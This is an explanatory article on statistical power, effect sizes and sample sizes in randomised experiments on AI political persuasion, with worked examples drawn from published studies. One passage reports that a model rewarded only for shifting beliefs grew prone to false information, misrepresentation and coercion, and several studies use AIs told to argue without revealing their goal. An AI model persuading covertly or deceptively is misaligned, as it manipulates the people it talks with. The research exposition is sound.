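# Sample Sizes and Effect Sizes in Human Experiments on AI Persuasion

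## How an experiment measures persuasion

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write political arguments and defend them in conversation. To test whether this changes people's opinions, researchers randomly assign some participants to read an AI-written message or talk with an AI, and others to do neither. They then compare the two groups' average opinions. The difference is the persuasive effect, which is positive when the first group's average is further toward the side the AI argued for.

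Persuasion effects are usually small compared with how much people's opinions ordinarily vary. The differences between persuasion tactics, meaning instructions or learned ways of arguing, are smaller still. What a study can show therefore depends largely on how many people took part.

### The standard design

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that follow the usual sequence. For the first, the researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Recruits wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world and why, and a language model screened out those whose answers were incoherent. The rest gave their age, education and political leanings. A computer then randomly assigned each person one of ten policy issues, such as whether the UK should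 cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

Participants rated the policy on three scales from 0 to 100: how far they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second answer so that a high number always meant agreement with the policy. A second random draw then assigned three-quarters of the participants to a conversation with an AI instructed to argue for the policy without revealing that goal, 5% to an AI-written message of about 200 words, and 20% to a control group. Most of the control group also chatted with an AI, but about cats, office work or iPhones. Persuasive conversations could run from two to ten turns, and across the three experiments they averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Everyone then answered the same three questions again, and a debrief explained the purpose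 of the study.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average later answers. The change within the AI group alone doesn't isolate this effect, because people often answer a little differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the AI. If both groups start at the same average, and agreement then rises by 12 points in the group that talked with the persuasive AI and by 2 points in the group that chatted about cats, the effect is 10 points. Adjusting for the earlier answers (covariate adjustment) removes much of the noise, because someone who began at 80 will probably finish near 80.

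Other studies change parts of this design, especially the control group. In an experiment with written messages, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, showed the control group nothing and measured attitudes only once, at the end. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed the control group an unrelated video. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group, a quarter of the participants, chatted with the AI about travel. When the control group sees nothing, the estimated effect of a persuasive chat includes any effect of simply spending several minutes with a friendly AI. Giving the control group an unrelated chat removes this from the estimate.

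Asking for opinions beforehand also has a drawback, since people may stick to their first answer to look consistent. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a 616-participant study of spoken conversations about feminism, therefore measured the main belief with a single question and placed two distractor questions beside it.

### Why random assignment supports a causal reading

Suppose a survey found that people who discuss politics with chatbots favour net zero more than other people do. The chatbots might have persuaded them, or these people might equally have been younger, greener or more open to argument to begin with. Random assignment removes the second explanation because it makes the groups match, on average, in age, party, stubbornness and traits that nobody measured. Any difference in opinion afterwards is due to the AI or to chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance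 alone would be likely to produce.

Random assignment rules out confounding only for the factors that researchers assign at random. In the 2024 experiment, participants saw messages from 24 models, and the larger models were more persuasive. A score for writing coherently and staying on topic seemed to explain the advantage. But researchers can't randomly assign a model's size or coherence, and models differ in many other ways, so Hackenburg and colleagues advised readers to treat that explanation as tentative.

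Dropout can also bias the comparison. If a pushy AI makes the people who disagree with it most quit the experiment, those who stay will look persuaded. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, at somewhat different rates in different groups. Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses after replacing each missing final attitude with the person's earlier one, and the key results held. Random assignment does not make paid volunteers on a website representative of the population.

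### From two averages to a conclusion

The example below is an invented experiment with 1,000 people in each group. Each number represents the later answer of 100 people.

| Group | Agreement on a 0–100 scale | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 15, 25, 30, 30, 45, 45, 60, 75, 85, 90 | 50 |
| AI conversation | 25, 35, 40, 40, 55, 55, 70, 85, 95, 100 | 60 |

The standard deviation, which is 25 points in both groups, measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. The standard error measures how much the estimated effect would vary if the researchers repeated the whole experiment with new people. For the 10-point difference here, the standard error is 1.1 points. With only 50 people in each group and the same spread of answers, it would be 5 points.

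A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. That gives 7.8 to 12.2 points in the large version and 0.2 to 19.8 in the small one. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% refers to how often such intervals would contain the true effect over a long run of valid studies. Any single interval either contains it or does not.

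The P value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero and every other assumption of the analysis held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is 0.05 or less. The small version only just meets this threshold. Had it found 8 points instead of 10, P would be 0.11 and the interval would run from about −2 to 18. It would be a mistake to read that nonsignificant result as showing no effect, because the interval also includes very large effects. The opposite mistake, reading a significant effect as an important one, is common with big samples, where a trivial effect can be highly significant. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

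Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant result when a true effect of a given size exists. If the true effect is 10 points, the version with 50 people per group has a power of about 52%, and the version with 1,000 per group is practically certain to find a significant result. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power. Greenland and colleagues calculate that two such studies will both reach significance at most 64% of the time. In about one case in three, only one will, and readers may mistake this for a contradiction.

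### One shift, three units

In the invented data, the AI conversation moved average agreement by 10 scale points. Dividing by the standard deviation of 25 gives a standardised effect, written *d*, of 0.4. Standardised effects can be compared across studies that used different scales, but they also depend on how much participants differ. The same 10 points would give 0.5 in a more uniform sample with a standard deviation of 20.

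The same answers can also be reduced to yes or no by counting everyone above 50 as a supporter. The control group then has 400 supporters and the AI group 600, so support rises by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. The reported effect is twice as large, although the people and conversations are the same.

These units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. Suppose the control group's two blocks of 100 people at 45 had instead been at different points, one at 35 and the other at 55, and the AI again added 10 points to every answer.

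| Control group | Scale points | Standardised effect | Change in share of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 0.40 | 20 percentage points |
| Two blocks moved | 10 | 0.39 | 0 percentage points |

In the second row, nobody crosses the midpoint, so the yes-or-no measure misses the shift. Reducing a scale to two categories loses information and usually statistical power, as *The use of continuous data versus binary data in MTC models* points out for clinical trials. But it produces a number that campaigners and journalists understand immediately.

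Published unit labels add to the confusion. Hackenburg and colleagues report average movement on the 0–100 scale and call the unit "percentage points". Chen and colleagues collected answers on a five-point scale, recoded each as support or non-support (opposition or indifference), and called the unit "scale points". Their average effect of 0.203 on an immigration question thus means about 20 more supporters per 100 people. That is a change in the share of supporters, whereas an effect of about 10 in Hackenburg and colleagues' study is an average movement along a scale, so 20 against 10 doesn't mean that AI had become twice as persuasive.

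Even in the same units, the effects would not be directly comparable, because the studies differed in whether the AI argued against the participant's view. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, it always did, while Hackenburg and colleagues had it argue for the assigned policy even to people who already agreed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation moved people 0.36 standard deviations against their original view. That would be 9 scale points if the standard deviation were 25, and nearly 11 if it were 30.

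### Three questions of rising difficulty

The easiest question is whether AI persuades at all. To answer it, the researcher compares an AI group with a control group. In the invented experiment, the effect is 10 points, about nine times the standard error of 1.1.

Testing whether one tactic or model persuades better than another is harder, because both persuade and the difference between them is small. In the 2025 experiments, an instruction to argue with facts beat a simple instruction to be persuasive by slightly more than 2 points. Even with 1,000 people per tactic, the standard error is 1.1 points without adjustment for earlier attitudes. A study of that size could easily answer the first question, but it would miss a true 2-point difference more than half the time.

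An experiment can show that two tactics differ only by testing the difference between them directly. Finding that one tactic differs significantly from the control group and the other does not is insufficient. Greenland and colleagues illustrate this with two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3. The first has a standard error of 2 and a P value of 0.13, and the second has a standard error of 1 and a P value of 0.003, so only the second is significant even though the estimates are identical.

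The hardest thing to measure is whether a tactic works better on some people than on others. Suppose half of each 1,000-person group opposed the policy at the outset. The researcher must estimate the gap between two tactics separately among opponents and supporters, then subtract one gap from the other. Because the estimate now depends on four groups of 500, the standard error doubles to 2.2 points, while the difference being measured is probably smaller still.

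Subgroup results are also easy to overread. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, the effect was 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed and 15.9 overall. This shows that opponents moved more than average, but not that any particular tactic works better on them than another. Part of the gap may arise because people who already agree have less room to move, since someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points. Initial opinions were also not randomly assigned, so other differences between opponents and supporters could explain the gap.

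### Where the tactics come from

Hackenburg and colleagues turned several tactics from theories about human persuaders into prompts, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation. The information prompt told the model to lead with new facts and evidence. Others called for storytelling, appeals to the listener's own moral values, evidence that similar people agree, or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before offering arguments. A debating prompt used rhetorical elements from UK Parliament transcripts. The computer randomly assigned a prompt to each conversation, so the experiment could compare the prompts' causal effects.

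Training can produce tactics that nobody specified. The same team used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict attitude change. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least twelve replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the model itself to favor whatever earns reward. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a small model rewarded only for shifting the receiver's belief became markedly more prone to false information, misrepresentation and coercion.

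Chen and colleagues instead used a language model to identify strategies in finished conversations. This can reveal tactics that researchers didn't list beforehand. But the persuader chose its tactics in response to each person, and they were not randomly assigned, so a link between a tactic and attitude change may not be causal.

Human participants are expensive, so some researchers look for strategies using simulated ones. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a persuader against a language model that plays the listener, and checks the listener's inner belief after every turn. The learned strategy also worked on simulated listeners that were not used in training. But simulated listeners can respond differently from people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 succeeded in 66% of its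 attempts on people who acted on their own preferences, and human persuaders succeeded in 45%. The same conversations would have succeeded far less often with a perfectly rational bot, so a researcher who tested tactics only on that bot would have rejected approaches that work on people.

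## How many participants a given effect requires

Researchers usually decide how many participants an experiment needs before they recruit anyone. They choose an effect they would not want to miss and a level of statistical power, then work out how small the standard error must be. The standard error shrinks as groups grow, so they can calculate the group size they need.

### The formula for two groups

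Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers and n the number of people in each group. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n). This formula gives the 1.1 points in the invented experiment with 1,000 people per group.

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all estimates would exceed that threshold, so the power would be only 50%. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. For 80% power, the true effect must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Gelman (2023) uses the same figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

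Writing δ for the true effect, the condition is δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n). Solving for n, and writing d for the standardised effect δ/σ, gives:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. Detecting an effect half as large requires a standard error half as large, which takes four times as many participants. An effect one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

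An experiment with 80% power has a 20% risk of missing a real effect, four times the usual 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none (guidance from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, 2021). For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 in the formula, which raises the constant from 15.7 to 21.0 and the number of participants needed by about a third.

### Sample sizes for questions about AI persuasion

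The table applies the formula to attitudes on a 0 to 100 scale, assuming a standard deviation of 30 points and no adjustment for earlier attitudes.

| True difference | Standardised effect (d) | People per group | Research question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 0.20 | 390 | Does an AI-written message persuade at all? |
| 2.3 points | 0.077 | 2,700 | Does an instruction to argue with facts beat a plain instruction to persuade? |
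| 1 point | 0.033 | 14,000 | Does a model persuade better than one about half its size? |
| 0.43 points | 0.014 | 76,000 | Does it help to give the AI personal information about the listener? |

The differences come from published estimates. In their 2024 experiment with written messages, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 5.77 points, and persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points each time model size grew by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit of its natural logarithm). A 1-point difference therefore corresponds to a model a little more than twice as large. The other two rows come from the 2025 conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the information prompt beat the plain one by 2.29 points and personalisation added 0.43 points. The next-best prompt beat the plain one by 1.37 points. Detecting the gap of about 0.9 points between the best tactic and the runner-up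 would therefore take nearly 17,000 people per tactic.

A standard deviation of 30 is on the cautious side. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports standard deviations of 29.2 points in the United States and 25.2 in the United Kingdom for ratings, from 0 to 100, of how warmly people felt towards those who disagreed with them on an important issue. These ratings measure feelings about opponents rather than policy attitudes, but the scale is the same. With a standard deviation of 25.2, every number in the "People per group" column would fall by about 29%, so the 1-point row would need 10,000 people instead of 14,000.

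The formula also works for yes-or-no outcomes, whose standard deviation is at most 50 percentage points. On the immigration question, Chen and colleagues estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 gained 3.4 percentage points more support than GPT-4.1. Without adjustment, detecting a true gap of that size could take up to 3,400 people per model.

Detecting smaller effects costs much more in participant wages. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) paid participants about $12 to $13 an hour in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. At $12.50 an hour and 15 minutes per person, wages for two groups would total about $2,500 for the 6-point row and about $480,000 for the 0.43-point row.

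These numbers account only for variation between participants. If researchers test only a few messages per model, the results also depend on which messages they chose, and adding participants doesn't reduce that source of error. If some participants never see the message or open the chat, the average effect shrinks and the required sample grows.

### Adjusting for what people thought before

Covariate adjustment reduces the required sample size to (1 − R²) times the unadjusted number, where R² is the share of the variance in final answers that earlier measurements can predict. With an R² of 0.5, detecting a 2.3-point effect requires about 1,300 people per group instead of about 2,700.

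When the earlier attitude is the only covariate, R² is the square of its correlation with the final attitude. A correlation of 0.8 gives an R² of 0.64, so the experiment needs 36% of the participants it would need without the covariate.

Some researchers instead analyse how much each person's answer changed, which is simpler but less efficient than adjusting for the earlier answer. If answers are equally spread out before and after, and correlate at ρ, analysing change multiplies the required sample by 2(1 − ρ), whereas adjustment multiplies it by (1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.8, the two methods require 40% and 36% of the original sample. At 0.4, analysing change requires 20% more people than ignoring the earlier answers, while adjustment requires 16% fewer.

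Hackenburg and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of R² in a real persuasion experiment. Their 95% confidence interval for the advantage of the information prompt ran from 1.84 to 2.75 points, which implies a standard error of 0.23. If their roughly 91,000 persuasive conversations were spread evenly over eight prompts, each prompt had about 11,400, which implies a standard deviation of about 17.5 points after adjustment. R² was then about 0.66 if the raw standard deviation was 30 points, or about 0.5 if it was 25. Asking for the attitude beforehand therefore reduced the number of participants they needed by between half and two-thirds.

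Further covariates usually add little once the model includes the earlier attitude. DiGiuseppe and Robison had planned to let an algorithm select additional covariates, but left them out after finding that the gains were marginal. Researchers should adjust only for variables measured before treatment. The length of the conversation, for example, may depend on how persuasive the AI was, so adjusting for it can bias the estimate.

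### Comparing many tactics at once

Eight tactics form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally persuasive and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, an average of 1.4 tests would be significant, and the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in two.

The Bonferroni correction holds that overall chance to 5% or less by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Each pair must then reach a P value of 0.05/28, or 0.0018, so the estimate must lie 3.12 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. For 80% power on a given pair, the formula becomes:

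n = 2(3.12 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 31.4 / d²

This is twice the original constant, so each tactic needs twice as many people. Detecting a 2.3-point difference between any given pair of the eight tactics would take about 5,350 people per tactic, or nearly 43,000 in all, before adjustment for earlier attitudes.

A researcher who only wants to test whether seven tactics beat a plain instruction needs seven tests instead of 28. The threshold is then 2.69 standard errors, and the sample per tactic grows by about 60% instead of doubling. Deciding in advance which comparisons matter thus reduces the number of participants needed. Holm's method also reduces it, because it applies the full correction only to the smallest P value and a progressively milder one to the rest. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch used this method for their planned comparisons.

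### Differences between subgroups

Suppose an AI message shifts opinion on a policy by 6 points on average, with a shift of 7.5 points among opponents and 4.5 among supporters. The difference between the subgroups, called an interaction, is 3 points, half the average effect. Detecting it takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect.

Gelman derives this factor from the standard errors and sizes of the two effects. Let N be the total number of people in the experiment. The average effect compares two groups of N/2, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction subtracts one subgroup's effect from the other's, so it uses four groups of N/4 and has a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice as large. The interaction is also half as large as the average effect. Its ratio to its standard error is therefore a quarter of the average effect's, and matching that ratio takes 4² = 16 times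 the sample. In the example, about 780 people in total would be enough for the average effect, while the difference between opponents and supporters would need about 12,600.

An experiment with 80% power to detect the average effect has only about 10% power to detect an interaction half that size, so without a larger sample it will usually miss the interaction. The few estimates that reach significance greatly exaggerate the interaction's size.

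The factor of 16 applies only if the interaction is half the average effect. If opponents moved by 9 points and supporters by 3, the interaction would equal the average effect and the factor would fall to 4. If opponents moved by 12 and supporters not at all, detecting the interaction would take no more people than detecting the average effect. Gelman considers half the average a reasonable default for a treatment whose effect varies but stays fairly stable. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types of interaction by shape and recommends a sample size for each.

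Published rules of thumb can seem to contradict each other because they define the size of an interaction differently. *Interaction analyses* (Baranger, 2019) measures both the interaction and the main effect as correlations. Under its rule, an interaction half the size of the main effect requires 4 times as many participants as the main effect, and one a quarter of the size requires 16 times as many. On that scale, a 3-point difference between subgroups is a quarter of the main effect when the average effect is 6 points, so Baranger's factor is 16 and the two rules agree.

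The methods blog Data Colada uses a different baseline, the effect that an earlier two-group study found in one setting. Suppose 100 people were enough to detect that effect, and a researcher suspects that some condition, such as telling participants they are talking to an AI, reduces it by 70%. Testing this takes 800 people, because it requires four groups, each four times as large as the original ones.

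The next table combines these calculations for a 2.3-point gap between two tactics. The last row is for testing whether that gap is 1.15 points larger among opponents than among supporters.

| Comparison | Total participants, no adjustment | With an R² of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tactics | 5,300 | 2,700 |
| Seven tactics, each against a plain instruction | 34,000 | 17,000 |
| All pairs of eight tactics | 43,000 | 21,000 |
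| Two tactics, difference between two equal subgroups | 85,000 | 43,000 |

### Factorial designs

A factorial design varies several things at once and assigns each independently at random, so every participant contributes to several comparisons. In the experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, each participant read about a political campaign that wanted to contact them. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign would use a human or an AI and whether it wanted to inform or persuade. Each country had 1,800 participants, about 450 in each of the four combinations. All 1,800 counted towards both the comparison of human with AI and the comparison of informing with persuading, with about 900 on each side. Two separate experiments of equal precision would have needed 3,600 participants in each country.

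Hackenburg and colleagues used the same principle on a larger scale. They randomly varied the model, the prompt, any extra training for persuasion and the use of personal information, so a single conversation could help estimate the effects of all four.

The saving applies to average effects but not to interactions, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's power analysis shows. Their analysis took its expected ratings from a small pretest.

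| Expected rating | Human | AI | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign wants to inform | 3.65 | 4.00 | 0.35 |
| Campaign wants to persuade | 4.10 | 4.85 | 0.75 |

The average effect of using an AI is 0.55, and the average effect of persuasive intent is 0.65. The interaction between them is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. In the researchers' simulation, a sample of 1,800 people had nearly 100% power to detect each average effect and 90% power to detect the interaction. The simple formulas also give 90% power for the interaction if the standard deviation is 1.3. The appendix states a standard deviation of 1.2, but the effect sizes listed beside it also correspond to 1.3.

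Answers in the real experiment varied more than that. On the question of whether the outreach threatened people's freedom to choose, the US standard deviation was 1.70, and the confidence interval implies roughly 73% power to detect an interaction of 0.40. None of the six interactions was significant in the US, while four of the six were significant in the UK, in the opposite direction from what the researchers predicted.

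Averaging over a factorial design can also hide opposite effects. Chen and colleagues combined four models with two prompts. On the immigration question, the information prompt and the plain prompt had similar effects when averaged over all models, at 19.6 and 21.0 percentage points. But with both issues combined, the information prompt lowered GPT-4.1's estimated effect by 4.4 percentage points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.8. The average depends on which models were tested and may not describe any one of them well.

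### Sharing a control group

Several tactics can share one control group, which requires fewer participants than giving each tactic its own. Because every tactic is compared with the shared group, it should be larger than any single tactic group. For a given total number of participants, comparisons of k tactics with the control group are most precise when the control group is √k times the size of each tactic group.

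Splitting 9,000 people evenly among eight tactics and a control group puts 1,000 in each group. The square-root rule puts about 2,350 in the control group and 830 in each tactic group. This lowers the variance of each comparison with the control group by 19% but raises the variance of each comparison between two tactics by 20%. The control group contributes nothing to a direct comparison of tactics, so a researcher who mainly wants to rank tactics should keep it small. Hackenburg and colleagues left out the control group when they compared training methods.

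Because all eight tactics are compared with the same control group, they will all look more persuasive than they are if that group happens to give unusually low answers.

With only two groups, an uneven split requires more participants in total than an even one to detect the same effect. A 2:1 split, which Chen and colleagues used on the minimum wage question, requires 12.5% more, and a 4:1 split requires 56% more. An uneven split can still be worthwhile if one condition is much cheaper to run than the other.

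### A worked example: warning people that a chatbot is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether accusations of political bias make a chatbot less persuasive. They recruited Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists. Before the conversation, a quarter of them saw no warning, a quarter read a general note about bias in AI, a quarter read a mild warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, and a quarter read a stronger version of that warning.

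The researchers planned for an effect of d = 0.15, a power of 90% and an R² of 0.50. For 90% power the constant is 21.0, so:

n = 21.0 / 0.15² × (1 − 0.50) ≈ 467

The researchers ran 10,000 simulated experiments instead of using the formula, and chose 500 people per group. The formula gives a power of about 92% for groups of that size, so the two methods agree. The four groups required 2,000 people in total, but the researchers aimed to recruit 2,500 because some would hold no misconception or would fail checks for AI-assisted answers.

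The final sample was 2,144, about 536 per group, but the R² was 0.156 instead of 0.50. One likely reason is that the study admitted only people who agreed at least moderately with a misconception, so their earlier answers differed little and could predict little about their later ones. With the lower R², the plan would have required about 790 people per group. The actual sample had about 76% power to detect an effect of 0.15.

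The experiment succeeded anyway because the effect was larger than planned for. The stronger warning left people 0.22 standard deviations closer to their misconception than no warning did, with a standard error of 0.056. On a scale from 0 to 4, average agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 with the stronger warning, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%.

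The sample was much too small to compare Democrats with Republicans. The estimated effect was larger among Democrats, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.40). If the sample had similar numbers from each party, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.11, and the study would need a true difference of about 0.31 standard deviations to have 80% power. That is larger than the average effect of the warning. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the two parties respond alike.

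### Choosing the smallest effect worth detecting

These calculations depend on the effect size that the researcher enters. DiGiuseppe and Robison derived theirs from a pilot study, in which a conversation had reduced agreement by 0.91 points with a standard deviation of 1.43. An effect of 0.15 standard deviations is about 0.21 points, or roughly a quarter of that reduction. They regarded a 25% cut in persuasion as a reasonable smallest effect of interest because a chatbot would still be very persuasive after losing a quarter of its effect, but they conceded that they had "no scientific justification for this number".

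That argument is sensible for bias warnings. If they reduced persuasion by only 10%, they would offer little protection, so failing to detect the effect would matter little. The argument would not apply to a campaign choosing between two tactics for millions of conversations, which might care about a difference of 1 point because switching to the better tactic costs almost nothing.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch instead planned for the effect found in a pretest. This gives the sample needed if the pretest was right, regardless of whether a smaller effect would also matter. It is also risky because small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect, and Baranger advises against basing a sample size on such studies. A smallest effect of interest can also serve as the bound for an equivalence test after the experiment.

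Defining it as a percentage is also complicated, because the percentage depends on how persuasive the conversation is without a warning. In the main experiment, agreement fell by 1.20 points without a warning instead of 0.91, so a 25% cut would have been 0.30 points instead of about 0.23, and easier to detect. Some of the 1.20 points may not be persuasion. People chosen for agreeing with a statement tend to agree somewhat less when asked again, with or without a conversation, and every group talked with ChatGPT, so the experiment could not measure that drop separately. If 0.20 points of the fall would have happened anyway, the conversation moved people by 1.00 point, and the stronger warning reduced persuasion by 34% instead of 28%.

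## What small experiments and pilots can and cannot show

Before a large experiment, researchers often run a pilot, a small trial version with perhaps 100 participants. A pilot is good for finding faults in the procedure, but its estimate of the persuasive effect is so imprecise that it can greatly understate or overstate how persuasive an AI is.

### Missing a real effect

Suppose a conversation with an AI truly moves people by 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and answers have a standard deviation of 30. A pilot puts 50 people in each of two groups, AI and control. The standard error is 30 × √(2/50) = 6 points, as large as the effect. To be significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 × 6 = 11.8 points from zero, which is about twice the true effect. About 17% of such pilots would find a significant effect.

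If the difference in the pilot is 4 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 16. The result is not significant, but the interval includes effects more than twice as large as the true effect, so it would be falsely reassuring to conclude that the AI doesn't persuade people. In about one in six such pilots, the AI group would end up less persuaded than the control group purely by chance.

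One safeguard is to calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the design would detect with 80% power. It equals 2.80 standard errors, or 16.8 points for this pilot. That is more than the 15.9 points the most persuasive conditions achieved in the 2025 conversation experiments.

### Exaggeration and sign errors

The pilots that do reach significance mislead in the opposite direction. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose a way to calculate by how much. The researcher assumes a plausible true effect, based on evidence from outside the study, and works out what would happen if many researchers repeated the same study. Let λ be the true effect divided by the standard error, and Φ(x) the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. Then:

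Power = Φ(λ − 1.96) + Φ(−λ − 1.96)

The first term is the probability of a significant result in the right direction, and the second is the probability of one in the wrong direction. The sign error is the second term divided by the power. The exaggeration is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. Gelman and Carlin find it by simulation, but for normally distributed estimates there is also an exact formula, in which φ is the height of the normal curve:

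Exaggeration = [φ(1.96 − λ) + φ(1.96 + λ) + λ(Φ(λ − 1.96) − Φ(−λ − 1.96))] / (λ × power)

The table applies these formulas to the pilot with 50 people per group. The last column is for the case where the pilot compares two tactics with a true difference of 2.3 points, which is the advantage of the information prompt over a plain instruction to persuade.

| | AI against control, 6 points | Two tactics, 2.3 points |
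|---|---|---|
| λ | 6/6 = 1 | 2.3/6 = 0.383 |
| Significant, right direction | Φ(−0.96) = 16.9% | Φ(−1.58) = 5.7% |
| Significant, wrong direction | Φ(−2.96) = 0.15% | Φ(−2.34) = 0.96% |
| Power | 17.0% | 6.7% |
| Sign error | 0.15/17.0 = 0.9% | 0.96/6.7 = 14% |
| Average significant estimate | 14.9 points | 14.2 points |
| Exaggeration | 14.9/6 = 2.5 | 14.2/2.3 = 6.2 |

The average significant estimate is almost the same in both columns, although one true effect is more than twice the other. The averages are close because an estimate has to exceed 11.8 points to be significant, whatever the true effect is. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the size of the true effect from the size of a significant estimate in this pilot.

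Both errors shrink as the sample grows. For the 2.3-point difference between tactics, the figures are:

| People per group | Power | Exaggeration | Sign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 6.2 | 14% |
| 200 | 12% | 3.2 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 1.6 | Below 0.1% |
| 2,700 | 80% | 1.1 | Practically zero |

Gelman and Carlin's rule of thumb is that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors when it is below 10%. One of their examples is a published study that found a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preferences between women at different points in their menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference, because voting intentions barely change during US presidential campaigns. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had a power of 6%, and a statistically significant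 estimate would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and be nearly ten times too large on average. They therefore reject the common idea that a significant result is especially impressive when it comes from a small sample.

These numbers depend on the assumed true effect, so Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of plausible values. In a blog post, *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016), Gelman recommended the calculations to others but said he would not typically use them himself, because he preferred not to summarise results by significance at all. This surprised Lakens (*Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, 2025), because Gelman and Carlin had urged researchers in the original paper to do the calculations both before and after collecting data. The disagreement is about how to report results. The estimates that get attention will be too large as long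 as researchers and journals focus more on significant ones.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

A researcher who wants to conclude that two tactics are practically equal needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a bound, such as 1 point, below which a difference would not matter. Two one-sided tests at the 5% level check whether the data rule out a difference of 1 point or more in either direction. Both tests are significant when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −1 and 1.

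If the tactics are truly equal, the number of people per group needed for 80% power is:

n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)² × 30² / 1² ≈ 15,400

The 1.282 replaces the usual 0.84 because both tests must succeed, so each can fail only 10% of the time. Covariate adjustment with an R² of 0.5 halves the required sample size to about 7,700. If the researcher only needs to show that a new tactic adds less than 1 point, and doesn't mind if it is worse, one test is enough and the required sample size without covariate adjustment falls to about 11,100.

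The required sample size rises steeply if the tactics differ slightly. If the true difference is 0.5 points, showing that it is below 1 point takes about 45,000 people per group, because the true difference is only half a point from that limit. The pilot with 50 people per group has a 90% interval that extends 9.9 points to either side, so even an estimate of exactly zero would rule out only differences of about 10 points or more.

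A difference can pass an equivalence test and still be significantly different from zero, for example if the estimate is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.2.

### When models appear to be equally persuasive

Before their 2024 experiment with written messages, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a pilot to choose training data. Many of the models they wanted to test could only continue a text, so they first had to train them to follow instructions. In the pilot, they trained three versions of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, each on 10,000 examples from a different public dataset, and compared them with Meta's own instruction-following version. Each version wrote 30 messages, and 2,325 people took part. No version was significantly more persuasive than another. The researchers concluded that the choice of dataset has a limited effect on persuasiveness, and that 10,000 examples are enough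 to match Meta's own training.

If the pilot assigned three-quarters of participants to AI messages, as the main experiment did, about 440 people read each version. With a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 2.0 points, which gives a 95% interval of ±4 points and a minimum detectable effect of 5.7 points. The pilot could therefore reliably detect a difference between two versions only if it was about as large as the entire effect of an average message in the main experiment (5.77 points). With a standard deviation of 25, the minimum detectable effect would be 4.7 points.

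The pilot was too imprecise to show that the training data hardly matter, but it was adequate for Hackenburg and colleagues' decision. They planned to train all the open models on the same dataset and needed one that wasn't much worse than the others. They chose the dataset that also produced messages closest to the 200 words they wanted.

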